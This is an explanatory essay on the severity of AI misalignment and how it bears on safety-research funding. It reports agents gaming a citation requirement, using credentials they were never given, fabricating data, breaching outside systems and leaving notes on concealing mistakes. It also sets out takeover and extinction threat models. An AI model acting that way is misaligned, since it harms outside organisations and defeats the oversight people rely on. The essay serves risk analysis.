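# How bad misaligned AI could be, and what that means for spending on safety research

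## What severity means and how it enters a spending decision

A misaligned AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. Experts disagree widely about how much harm such a system could do. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never become capable enough, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence written with guidance from more than 100 experts, concludes that loss of control over AI is a risk of "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity". Severity means how bad an outcome is if it happens, regardless of how likely it is. Anyone who funds safety research has to consider both severity and likelihood when deciding how much to spend.

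### Misalignment and misuse

In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published six reports of unexpected behaviour by its models together with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. One report concerned an agent, meaning an AI system that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*, the agent had to name lakes larger than 5 million square metres and support its answer with a web citation. It found the right lakes but no citation, so it uploaded its own answer to the internet and cited that, which gave the answer no independent support. In a more serious case, which TheWrap's *OpenAI Shares 6 'Concerning' Incidents Involving Its AI Models* also describes, an agent looking for earnings figures used, without permission, an access key it had found online. It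 still failed to find the figures and made them up.

Aims like these can arise without anyone wanting them. Sometimes developers reward a stand-in for what they want. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, without making the answers more accurate. In other cases, a system learns the wrong goal from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot.

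*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), written at Google DeepMind, sorts harms from AI by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse, a person does, such as a hacker who gets an AI system to help attack critical infrastructure against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the AI system itself knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. The paper uses "knowingly" loosely, to include learned biases that work like an instinct. It puts plain mistakes in a separate category, such as when an AI system overloads a power line because it has no information that the line needs repair. Another category covers harms that come from many people, firms and systems interacting, where correcting any single one of them would not have helped.

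Real cases can mix misuse and misalignment. A misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy its weights (the numbers that make up the model) out of the developer's control. The distinction still matters for a budget because the remedies differ. Vetting users keeps hackers away from a dangerous model but does nothing about a misaligned one. Solving one problem also doesn't solve the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, point out that a fully aligned system would serve the people who control it even if their goals were thoughtless or malicious.

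### Four things inside "how bad"

The lake agent did no significant damage, but the same kind of fault can do much more harm in a more capable system with access to more. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, set up by the UN General Assembly, names three conditions for losing control of an AI system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. The Panel finds that all three were present in summer 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It does not predict a severe loss of control from this, but it also does not take the uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable.

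When people call a possible AI disaster "very bad", they may mean that it harms many people, that it harms each of them badly, that no one could repair the damage, or that the result is much worse than what would have happened otherwise. A disaster can be severe in one of these ways and mild in another. For example, a system that scrambles the payroll of a large country harms tens of millions of people slightly, while one that causes a chemical leak might kill five hundred people and harm no one else.

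Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) make part of this separation in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a study from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research. Their severity axis combines how many people an event affects with how badly it affects them, and their persistence axis records how hard the harm is to interrupt. They place 12 scenarios from the literature on these axes and divide them into three degrees: deviations, which people can contain fairly easily; "bounded" loss of control, which is very damaging and difficult to contain but possible to end; and "strict" loss of control, which they identify with extinction. Because they used economic impact as the stand-in for both axes, their graph cannot show how far severity and persistence diverge.

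The value of everything that follows a disaster depends on whether recovery is possible. Survivors can rebuild after a war or a plague, but extinction leaves nobody to do so. Bengio and colleagues' definition of loss of control covers cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its scheme for responding to incidents on the distinction between costly and impossible, since an emergency response can help only while control can still be regained. Recovery also depends on somebody noticing the problem. Engadget reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, repeatedly left instructions during its training for later versions of itself on how to conceal mistakes. Such concealment could let a repairable fault continue until it is much harder to repair.

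The comparison with what would have happened otherwise is the easiest of the four to forget. If an AI system wipes a hospital's records the day before a ransomware gang would have done it, the hospital loses them only one day sooner than it would have anyway. The same reasoning applies to human extinction. Someone who expects a future under human control to be very good will consider extinction a greater loss than someone who expects that future to be short and violent.

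### The levels of harm

The table sets out six levels, using a world population of 8.2 billion.

| Level | What happens | Deaths | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contained incident | An AI system does damage and people stop it | None or few | Usually quick |
| Limited disaster | Serious harm to a region, an industry or a large group | Up to 10% of the people alive (820 million) | Possible, perhaps slow |
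| Global catastrophe | More than 10% of the people alive die, and some survive | More than 820 million | Uncertain |
| Extinction | Every human dies | 8.2 billion | None |
| Disempowerment | Humans survive but permanently lose control over their collective future | Anywhere from few to billions | None, by definition |
| Outcome worse than extinction | Suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has existed on Earth | Any number | Possibly none |

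Studies define "catastrophe" differently. Several forecasting studies use the 10% line for a global catastrophe. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate AI risks on a five-point scale whose top level, "catastrophic", begins at 1 million deaths or $100 billion of damage. The two death thresholds differ by a factor of 820, and an accident that killed 2 million people would be catastrophic on the five-point scale but a limited disaster in the table. Comparing two probabilities of "catastrophe" therefore requires checking the threshold behind each.

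Three other terms overlap with the rows. An AI takeover is an event in which misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power from humans, and it can lead to several of these outcomes. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, for instance, count both extinction and a permanent loss of human control as takeover catastrophes. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally permanent loss of most of what the future could have been, so disempowerment counts as one only if the future turns out poorly after humans lose control of it. An s-risk is a risk of the outcome in the last row.

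The first four rows are ordered by increasing deaths, but the last two do not continue that order. Disempowerment may involve few deaths, or none, and still be irreversible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* notes that permanent loss of control will not always lead to extinction or catastrophe, and that the results could range from dystopia to the complete marginalisation of humanity. We cannot use death counts to rank such a future against a plague that kills a billion people and leaves the survivors free.

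The severity scale that Saeri and colleagues used places "authoritarian lock-in", a dictatorship that nobody can ever remove, in the same top level as 1 million deaths. They concede in a footnote that it might belong nearer to 100 million. The scale's money thresholds are also open to doubt, because it equates $100 billion of damage with 1 million deaths, which values each death at $100,000, far less than American regulators would. Stix and colleagues left disempowerment out of their scheme because its nature is uncertain. An average severity score can therefore include a hidden judgement about how many deaths are as bad as a loss of freedom, and a scale that ends in extinction has no level for outcomes in which people survive without power.

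### From severity to the value of research

Expected loss is the probability of an outcome multiplied by its severity, summed over the possible outcomes. Research is worth the amount by which it lowers that sum. In the simplest case there is one possible disaster. Write *p*₀ for its probability without the research and *p*₁ for its probability with it, and write *V*(good) and *V*(bad) for the value of the world without and with the disaster. The expected value of the future is then

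without the research: *p*₀ × *V*(bad) + (1 − *p*₀) × *V*(good)

with the research: *p*₁ × *V*(bad) + (1 − *p*₁) × *V*(good)

Subtracting the upper line from the lower one leaves

**value of the research = (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × (*V*(good) − *V*(bad))**

The left-hand factor is how much the research reduces the probability compared with what would have happened without it. This depends on tractability, which is how much a given amount of additional work reduces the problem. If another laboratory would have found the same technique a month later, the grant that paid for it lowered the risk for only one month.

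Severity enters through the right-hand factor, the difference between *V*(good) and *V*(bad). *V*(good) is the average value of all the futures that could follow if this disaster does not happen, including those with wars, pandemics and the misuse of AI by people. *V*(bad) is the value of the future if the disaster does happen. Extinction would leave no humans to enjoy that future, while disempowerment could leave them with anything from a dreadful life to a tolerable one. Much of the disagreement about severity is about how bad disempowerment would be.

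Because the two factors multiply, the severity of an outcome is no reason to fund work that doesn't make it less likely. Institutions that rank risks by size can easily overlook this. Saeri and colleagues cite ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, as advising organisations to allocate effort in proportion to expected harm. That rule works if each unit of effort removes the same fraction of every risk. But when a large risk is hard to reduce and a smaller one is easy to reduce, following the rule puts more money into the large one merely because of its size.

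Suppose a disaster has a 5% chance of happening, and a research programme lowers that chance to 4.9%. Both probabilities are invented for illustration. The table counts only the lives of the 8.2 billion people now alive.

| If the disaster kills | Expected deaths at 5% | Expected deaths at 4.9% | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| everyone | 410 million | 401.8 million | 8.2 million |
| half of humanity | 205 million | 200.9 million | 4.1 million |
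| 1% of humanity | 4.1 million | 4.018 million | 82,000 |

The mathematician Timothy Gowers uses the same arithmetic in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). He writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. "A 0.1% reduction" is ambiguous, and his figure requires a cut of 0.1 percentage points, such as from 5% to 4.9%. A cut of 0.1% of the original 5% would save only 410,000 expected lives, a twentieth as many.

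An expected life saved is also an average over possibilities. In 999 cases out of 1,000 the programme changes nothing, because the disaster would have happened regardless or would never have happened. In the remaining case it saves everyone the disaster would have killed. Whether to fund the programme also depends on its cost. If it cost $1 billion, each expected life saved would cost about $122 in the top row and about $12,200 in the bottom row. A government could compare those figures with the value of a statistical life, which is the total amount people would give up for small cuts in their risk of death that add up to one expected death avoided.

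The hundredfold gap between the rows comes entirely from severity, but a difference in tractability can offset it. Research that cut the chance of the 1% disaster by 10 percentage points, say from 15% to 5%, would save 8.2 million expected lives, the same number as the 0.1-point cut in the chance of extinction.

The calculation should also include the programme's side effects. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current techniques for aligning AI plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely, because a system that reliably obeys is more useful to someone with bad aims. They add that, in principle, alignment methods need not have this effect. If the programme lowers the chance of extinction through misalignment by 0.1 percentage points but raises the chance of extinction through misuse by 0.04, the net reduction is 0.06 points, and the expected number of lives saved falls from 8.2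 million to 4.92 million.

The formula as written covers only work that makes a disaster less likely. Other work, such as plans for shutting down or isolating a system that has escaped control, aims to make a disaster less deadly. If the chance of disaster stayed at 5% but such plans reduced the death toll from everyone to half of humanity, they would save 205 million expected lives, 25 times as many as the research programme in the top row. This estimate assumes the plans succeed, which nobody has shown they could do against a system capable of killing everyone.

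Nobody knows which row of the table applies, so a funder should average the rows, weighted by how likely each one is. The most severe row tends to dominate the average. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 10% chance that the disaster, if it came, would kill everyone and a 90% chance that it would kill 1%. The 0.1-point cut then saves about 894,000 expected lives, more than nine-tenths of them from the extinction case. If the funder's 10% were 5% instead, the total would fall by nearly half. So even a funder who thinks an AI disaster probably wouldn't cause extinction needs to estimate the probability that it would.

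## How many people could be harmed or killed

In 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic got into the computer systems of outside organisations. No deaths or injuries are known to have resulted. A takeover by misaligned AI systems could kill billions of people, and researchers disagree about whether anyone would survive one. Lawmakers and companies have set thresholds for catastrophic harm between these extremes, the lowest at about 50 people.

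### The damage in 2026

The largest breach was at Hugging Face in July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services. The company found no tampering with its public models and datasets, and it verified that its published software was clean. According to Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, whose names suggest a link to the test they were taking, and the only customer records they read were technical data about searches. OpenAI (2026) found that its models had also used four accounts on other services, with no sign of wider harm to those services.

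Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised servers, revoked the affected credentials and advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. Neither company estimated the cost of the damage in these statements, and the precautions may end up costing more than the breach. OpenAI accepted slower research in exchange for tighter controls. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

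It took longer to establish how far the agents had gone. In a technical report from late August, OpenAI disclosed that the agents had entered other outside systems and that it had missed several warning signs (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The extent also depends on what counts as part of the incident. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI treats incidents involving the UK's AI Security Institute and the testing company Irregular as separate.

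Anthropic responded to the breach by searching 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six, or about one in 23,500, in which a Claude model had gained access to a real organisation's systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the damage at three organisations. In the incident Anthropic considered most serious, the model extracted credentials at a company and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. In the third, a model compromised a single application.

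The earliest of these intrusions was in April. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July, and the two it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

The Australian government also learned of an intrusion from the developer. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal run by Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to OpenAI's email to the agency responsible, quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, deleted data or kept a way back in. The agency read the email on 11 September, 84 days after the breach.

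Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later described the breach as minor, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. It was minor in the number of people affected. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists earlier Australian data breaches, including one in 2024 at MediSecure, an electronic prescription service. That breach exposed the personal and health information of about 12.9 million people and eventually forced the company into administration.

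How much of this harm came from misalignment is debatable. Anthropic considers its own cases closer to operational failures, because the testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. It found no model pursuing a goal of its own. However, one of its models kept attacking a company after recognising that it was real. OpenAI said that in the Australian case its models took actions it did not intend.

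The small scale of the damage is also weak evidence of how much harm agents with the same access could do. The agents inside Hugging Face were looking for the answers to a test and had little use for anything else. An agent with a reason to destroy data could have done far more harm there. At the organisations that Anthropic contacted, and at the Australian agency, such an agent would have had weeks or months before anyone noticed.

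### Where law and company policy draw the line

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a model could materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also take one of a few forms, such as expert-level help with a biological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack that a model conducts without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

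New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion of damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that would bring it closer to California's law, so the final text may not include the figure of 100.

OpenAI sets a much higher threshold in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. The April 2025 version covers "severe harm", defined as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, so these figures may change too.

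| Threshold | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| RAISE Act (New York), as passed in June 2025 | At least 100 dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| "Catastrophic" in the expert survey by Saeri and colleagues | 1 million dead | $100 billion |
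| Global catastrophe in several forecasting studies | More than 820 million dead | No figure |

OpenAI's threshold is at least 40 times that of California's SB 53 for people harmed and at least 200 times for financial damage. If an AI system attacked a hospital network without human oversight and 60 patients died, the event would be catastrophic under SB 53 but far short of severe harm under OpenAI's policy. The expert survey has a higher threshold than OpenAI for deaths and a lower one for money, so a deadly accident could meet only OpenAI's threshold, while a purely financial disaster could meet only the survey's.

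None of the 2026 incidents came near any of these thresholds, but governments acted anyway. After the Medicare breach, Australia accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review, Head Topics reports. It plans to create an AI safety regulator and set mandatory safety standards, and it will consider a criminal offence for companies that fail to prevent such behaviour.

A legal threshold determines which risks developers have duties about. It is much less useful for estimating how severe a disaster could be, because it puts everything above the threshold into one category. Under SB 53, an incident that kills 51 people and one that kills all 8.2 billion are both catastrophic. To calculate the expected loss, a funder needs to estimate how likely different death tolls above the threshold are.

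### Deaths in an AI takeover

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guesses that about 50% of the people alive would die in expectation in an AI takeover, and that there would be about a 25% chance of human extinction. Both figures assume that a takeover happens and don't account for how likely that is. He describes the notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative.

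His definitions affect the numbers. He counts people as dead if AI systems turn them into extremely different people without their informed consent, for instance by rewiring their brains to approve of everything the systems do. But he does not count people as dead if they agree to have their brains scanned and to continue as digital copies. Extinction means that every human is dead within 300 years of the takeover, as a result of it. His estimate excludes peaceful handovers in which AI systems gain power by trading with humans and largely keep their side of the deals.

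Greenblatt considers three causes of death: the industrial expansion that would follow a takeover, the takeover itself, and an active wish to kill people.

**Industrial expansion.** Greenblatt expects that if AI systems held all the power and had no reason to keep humans alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial growth. Even without being hostile to humans, the systems or their successors might boil the oceans, take the biosphere apart for energy and materials, or kill people who got slightly in the way.

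However, the systems would give up very little by keeping people alive. Greenblatt thinks it would probably delay their expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. That delay would lose them well under one billionth of the resources they could eventually reach in space. A billionth of a million dollars is a tenth of a cent. Even preserving the Earth's environment would probably take less than a billionth of those resources. A system might therefore spare everyone even if its goals gave human survival a very small weight.

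The commenter whose objections come up below gives an example with invented values. Suppose an AI system loses 1 unit of value for each living person it kills and gains 1,000 units from each star it uses for its own purposes. It would lose 8 billion units by killing 8 billion people, so it would give up as many as 8 million stars, a tiny part of what it could reach, to avoid killing them. If it also gains only 10 units from each star it lets humans use, it would keep every star for itself and leave people only what they needed to survive.

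Greenblatt sees two main reasons a misaligned AI might spare people. Its goals might include some regard for them, left over from its training. Or others who care about humans might give it an incentive to spare them. These could be aliens it meets later, or parties it never meets but can "trade acausally" with, meaning that each side does what the other would want because it predicts that the other will do the same.

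A slight concern would not always be enough. Greenblatt gives three situations in which it could fail:

- The system is impatient, so that even a month's delay matters to it. Greenblatt adds that most impatient systems would also be less interested in taking over, and more willing to accept a deal from humans.
- Many AI systems are racing one another to expand and cannot coordinate. Any one of them that stopped to protect people might lose a substantial share of its resources to the others.
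- The system makes a mistake, or never gets round to it. People and organisations are bad at acting on very small priorities, even cheap ones, and an AI system might be too.

He thinks there is perhaps an 85% chance that AI systems would have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive, and about a 20% chance that such a motive would not be enough. The chance that such a motive exists and is enough is therefore 0.85 × 0.80 = 68%, which he rounds to 70%. He also sees perhaps a 30% chance of a much stronger motive, above one part in a thousand, which would probably overcome the obstacles, so he lowers the 20% to 15%. This raises the result to 0.85 × 0.85 = 72%. He raises it a little more because some AI systems might not want to expand quickly at all.

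That leaves about a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a high fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. The expected death toll is about 30% of people. Extinction accounts for 15 percentage points of that, cases where a high fraction die but some survive account for 7, and cases with fewer deaths account for about 7 more.

AI systems might kill people during a takeover, either to win power or to hold on to it. Greenblatt thinks the toll could be a majority of humanity or almost nobody. Weaker systems would tend to kill more people, because they would find it harder to be sure of winning while leaving most people alive. Failed attempts by other systems could add to the toll, for example if one of them released a pandemic. A system might also kill fewer people for reasons such as keeping human allies during the transition. If industrial expansion does not cause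 extinction, he guesses that the takeover kills about 25% of people in expectation and has a 5% chance of killing everyone.

Even if the system cared slightly about humans, this would do little to lower the toll, because sparing people could now make the system lose. Safety work could lower the toll even without preventing a takeover in the long run, for instance by preventing some of the attempts that would have failed.

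An AI system might actively want to kill people. Humans feature heavily in the training of AI systems, so a system might develop goals that are specifically about humans, and some of those goals could involve killing them. A system might also harm people to carry out a threat, which could lead to outcomes worse than death. Greenblatt considers all this unlikely, because he expects that an AI system that reflected on its goals would settle on something less specific than what happens to the people now alive. He gives an 8% chance of many deaths from this cause, including a 4% chance of extinction.

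| Cause | Chance of extinction | Expected share of people who die |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | 5% | About 25% |
| An active wish to kill | 4% | No figure, but a small part of the total |
| All causes | About 25% | About 50% |

The three chances of extinction add up to 24%. If they are independent, the combined chance is 1 − (0.85 × 0.95 × 0.96), or about 22%. Greenblatt uses 25%. In the other 75% of cases he estimates that around 35% of people die from all causes together. The total is then

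**25% × 100% + 75% × 35% = 25% + 26% = 51%**

or about half. With 8.2 billion people alive, that is about 4.2 billion expected deaths.

Greenblatt does not derive the 35%, but his other figures roughly support it. Outside the cases where everyone dies, industrial expansion kills about 16% of people (14 percentage points out of 85) and the takeover kills about 21% (20 out of 95). An active wish to kill accounts for about 3%, if "many deaths" means four-fifths of humanity. If these causes are independent, the share of people who survive all three is 0.84 × 0.79 × 0.97, or about 64%, so about 36% die.

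If the probability of a takeover were 10%, a number chosen only for illustration, the chance of extinction through takeover would be 2.5% and the expected number of deaths would be about 420 million.

### Whether a takeover would mean extinction

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute predict that a superhuman AI system built with methods like today's would leave no survivors. They argue that developers using these methods cannot choose the system's goals, and that whatever those goals turned out to be, the system would almost certainly find better uses for the Earth's matter and energy than keeping people alive. Their prediction starts from someone building such a system, while Greenblatt assumes that a takeover has already happened.

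Greenblatt agrees with them that AI systems with all the power and no motive to spare humans would kill everyone. But he disagrees that such a motive is very unlikely, and he finds the replies he has heard to his arguments unconvincing. He originally wrote the notes because someone else's estimates of deaths and extinction seemed much too low to him.

A commenter on the Redwood Research post accepts the structure of the argument but not Greenblatt's 85%. The commenter cannot honestly go above 10–15% for AI systems caring even a little about keeping humans alive, and goes through the possible sources one at a time:

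- About 1% for concern that comes from training. Giving an AI system real concern for actual people would take a great deal of success at alignment, and developers who had managed that would probably have prevented the takeover. A partial success would more likely produce a system that fills its world with crude simulations of happy humans.
- About 1% for a trade with humans in other branches of the universe, which exist on some interpretations of quantum mechanics. If humanity loses here, the commenter expects that it loses in nearly all of them, so the few surviving branches would have very little to offer.
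- About 5–10% for trade with aliens. They would have to want humans in particular to survive, and not accept a trillion other happy beings instead.

The commenter's doubt about training is similar to Greenblatt's reason for thinking AI systems are unlikely to want to kill people. He expects that AI systems, on reflection, would not keep goals so closely tied to the particular people now alive. That would make them less likely to hate those people, but also less likely to protect them. The argument does not affect trade in the same way, because the other party could ask for these particular people to survive. An estimate as high as 85% therefore seems to rely quite heavily on trade. Greenblatt says he ran out of time to discuss the sources of concern in detail.

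Putting the commenter's numbers into Greenblatt's calculation raises the chance of a high death toll from industrial expansion from 25% to almost 90%. If the chance of a slight concern is 10–15%, and it suffices 85% of the time, then it saves people in only about 9–13% of cases. In nearly all other cases where the AI systems expand, industrial expansion would kill most or all of humanity.

Expected deaths rise by much less. Even a takeover that was certain to kill everyone would kill 8.2 billion people, about twice Greenblatt's estimate of 4.2 billion. For someone who counts only the deaths of people now alive, replacing his estimate with Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion would roughly double the value of preventing a takeover, while raising the probability of a takeover from 1% to 10% would multiply that value by ten.

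Greenblatt thinks that moderate disagreement here, such as a move from 25% to 90% expected deaths, should rarely change what anyone does. He argues that, on typical views, a takeover would be very bad even if most people survived, because humans would lose control and the future would probably be much worse. His claim is less convincing for a funder who cares mainly about deaths. That move makes a takeover 3.6 times as deadly, which could decide whether an expensive research programme is worth its cost.

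### Whether AI could physically kill everyone

RAND, an American research institute, published a study in 2025 on whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer and his colleagues began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too numerous, widely dispersed and adaptable. They then looked for a scenario that would disprove this. They examined what an AI system would have to do to kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or deliberate heating of the climate.

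A RAND team found that human extinction would be very hard for AI to cause, but could not rule it out. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if it blocked out enough sunlight to cause a global winter. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave about 820,000 alive, and an AI system would then have to find and kill them. The team thought gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide could in principle make the planet uninhabitable, but only if they were produced on an industrial scale. *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a Scientific American article by one of the RAND scientists, describes the work for general readers.

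According to the study, an AI system in any of these scenarios would have to aim at extinction, control the physical systems involved, and get people to help while hiding what it was doing. It would also have to keep running without humans to maintain it, because some of the killing would happen after society had collapsed. Each of these requirements gives people a chance to notice the attempt and stop it.

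This approach is limited to methods the researchers could think of. A much more capable AI system might find another, or combine several that would each leave survivors. A failure to find an easy route to extinction is therefore better evidence about what AI systems at or near human ability could do than about what far more capable ones could do.

The study also applies to only part of Greenblatt's estimate. It considers AI systems that set out to kill everyone while people can still resist, which corresponds to the takeover itself. Greenblatt gives only a 5% chance that the takeover itself causes extinction. He gives a 15% chance that industrial expansion causes it later, after humans have lost all power to resist, and this would not require the systems to aim at extinction. Someone persuaded by the RAND study could cut the 5% to zero and still put the total chance of extinction, given a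 takeover, at nearly 20%.

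## Survival without control, and the value of a future run by AI

Greenblatt estimates about a three in four chance that some humans would survive an AI takeover. The survivors would have permanently lost control of the future, which some researchers consider nearly as bad as extinction. Others doubt that this has to be bad, because the survivors might live well or the AI systems might build something worthwhile.

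Humans could lose control in two ways. AI systems could seize power, or people could hand over tasks and decisions one by one, because AI does each of them better or more cheaply, until human labour, votes and spending no longer have much effect.

### When AI systems seize power

AI systems can gain power without humans losing it. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes power *over* people, the ability to get them to do what they otherwise wouldn't, from power *to* do things, the capacity for a broad range of actions. A researcher who cures cancer gains wealth and the power that comes with it, but the patients gain too. The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that money, energy and computers help with almost any goal. This reason concerns power to do things, so showing that humans would end up with less power requires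 a further argument.

Bales describes three kinds of loss, each of which depends on different facts about the AI systems.

| Kind of loss | What happens to humans | What makes it likely |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | AI systems use illegitimate power over them | The systems gain by controlling people, and force works better than trade |
| Incapacitation | They can no longer build good lives, with food, shelter and relationships | The systems' goals are so broad that they take what people need |
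| Disenfranchisement | They lose their influence over the direction of civilisation | The systems' goals call for vast resources over long periods |

The conditions for domination are fairly narrow. A weak AI system could not control people, and a very strong one might have no reason to, because it could do all the work itself and would have nothing to fear from them. Only systems between these extremes would have both the means and the motive, and Bales leaves open whether any system would fall in that range. Even for such a system, paying people might be safer than using force, because people could retaliate or side with rival AI systems.

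The other two losses depend mainly on how broad the systems' goals are. A system that has to advise on one share purchase within the next minute has little use for a continent's farmland. But if a system's goal is to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, it could always use more resources, and taking them could leave people destitute even if it never gave them orders.

Disenfranchisement can also happen without the other two. Bales imagines humans keeping most of the Earth while AI systems use the rest of the Milky Way to build a civilisation in which humans have no say. The systems might leave the Earth alone because they care slightly about people, or because humans have weapons that make it not worth fighting over.

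Bales thinks the case for expecting radical disempowerment is relatively strong if AI systems become far more capable than humans, have very broad goals and seek power without limit. However, he finds the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative. The 2026 breaches only partly support the assumptions. The agents inside Hugging Face took access that nobody had given them, but their goal, finding test answers, was very narrow. Bales also mostly sets aside how bad each kind of loss would be, so we can't learn from his paper whether disempowerment is nearly as bad as extinction.

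### When people hand power over

Humans could also lose control without any AI system trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they need people to run. If AI removes that need, people lose much of their influence, including influence they never had to exercise deliberately.

In the economy, the process would go roughly like this:

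1. People now earn money by working and steer production by spending it. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%.
2. AI systems become better than people at nearly all mental work. Firms that insist on human decisions lose business to firms that don't. Training for jobs that AI will soon do stops being worthwhile, which speeds up the change.
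3. Wages stop being the main way that money reaches households. Unless governments redistribute on an unprecedented scale, households can buy less.
4. Production follows the money, so more and more of it serves whatever the AI systems and the firms that run them are doing.

The change could look harmless for years. In the simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete, so workers who judged the change by their pay would notice the danger late.

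A state depends on its people for taxes, for officials who use their judgement, and for soldiers and police, who might refuse an order. If most revenue comes from AI profits and AI systems do the policing, a government loses little by ignoring its citizens. Elections might continue while politicians rely on AI systems to recommend and draft laws. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and have less need to answer to taxpayers. Oil revenue doesn't always weaken democracy, since Norway has earned a great deal from oil and remained a democracy. But Norwegians still do the country's work and staff its army, so Norway doesn't show what would happen if a state didn't need its people.

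Culture has had a similar safeguard, because a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to die out with them. If AI systems can create ideas and pass them on to one another, an idea could spread widely while harming every human who adopts it.

One of these systems might correct another. For instance, the state could tax AI firms and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this moves the problem to the state. Citizens who once funded the government would depend on it for their living, just as it came to need them less. Firms made rich by AI could also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion in their favour.

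The result could be mild or severe. In what the paper calls relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps richer than today, while their share of economic and political influence shrinks towards zero. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy is booming.

The gradual route could end in human disempowerment even if every AI system involved were aligned and did exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems is not sufficient. They call for work on measuring human influence, rules that keep people in charge of critical decisions, and research on aligning whole institutions. A funder who thinks this route is likely has reason to pay for some of that work as well as research on the models themselves.

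The argument that the loss of control would be permanent is less convincing than the argument about incentives. In the mild version, people would keep their money and votes for a long time and could use them to change course. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to prevent this, because a country that held back would fall behind. They also think AI surveillance could eventually stop a revolt before it began. A permanent loss is therefore possible, but its likelihood depends on whether countries could agree to hold back together, and the paper gives no estimate of that. Kulveit and colleagues believe people can still intervene, but add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan.

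### Is disempowerment nearly as bad as extinction?

Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* breaks the argument for the danger into six premises. The first five lead to misaligned AI systems permanently disempowering nearly all of humanity. The sixth is that this would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gave it a 95% probability if the others hold, the highest of the six.

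The reasoning behind such a high figure can be set out in five premises:

1. Most of what is at stake lies in the long-term future, including what someone eventually does with resources beyond the Earth.
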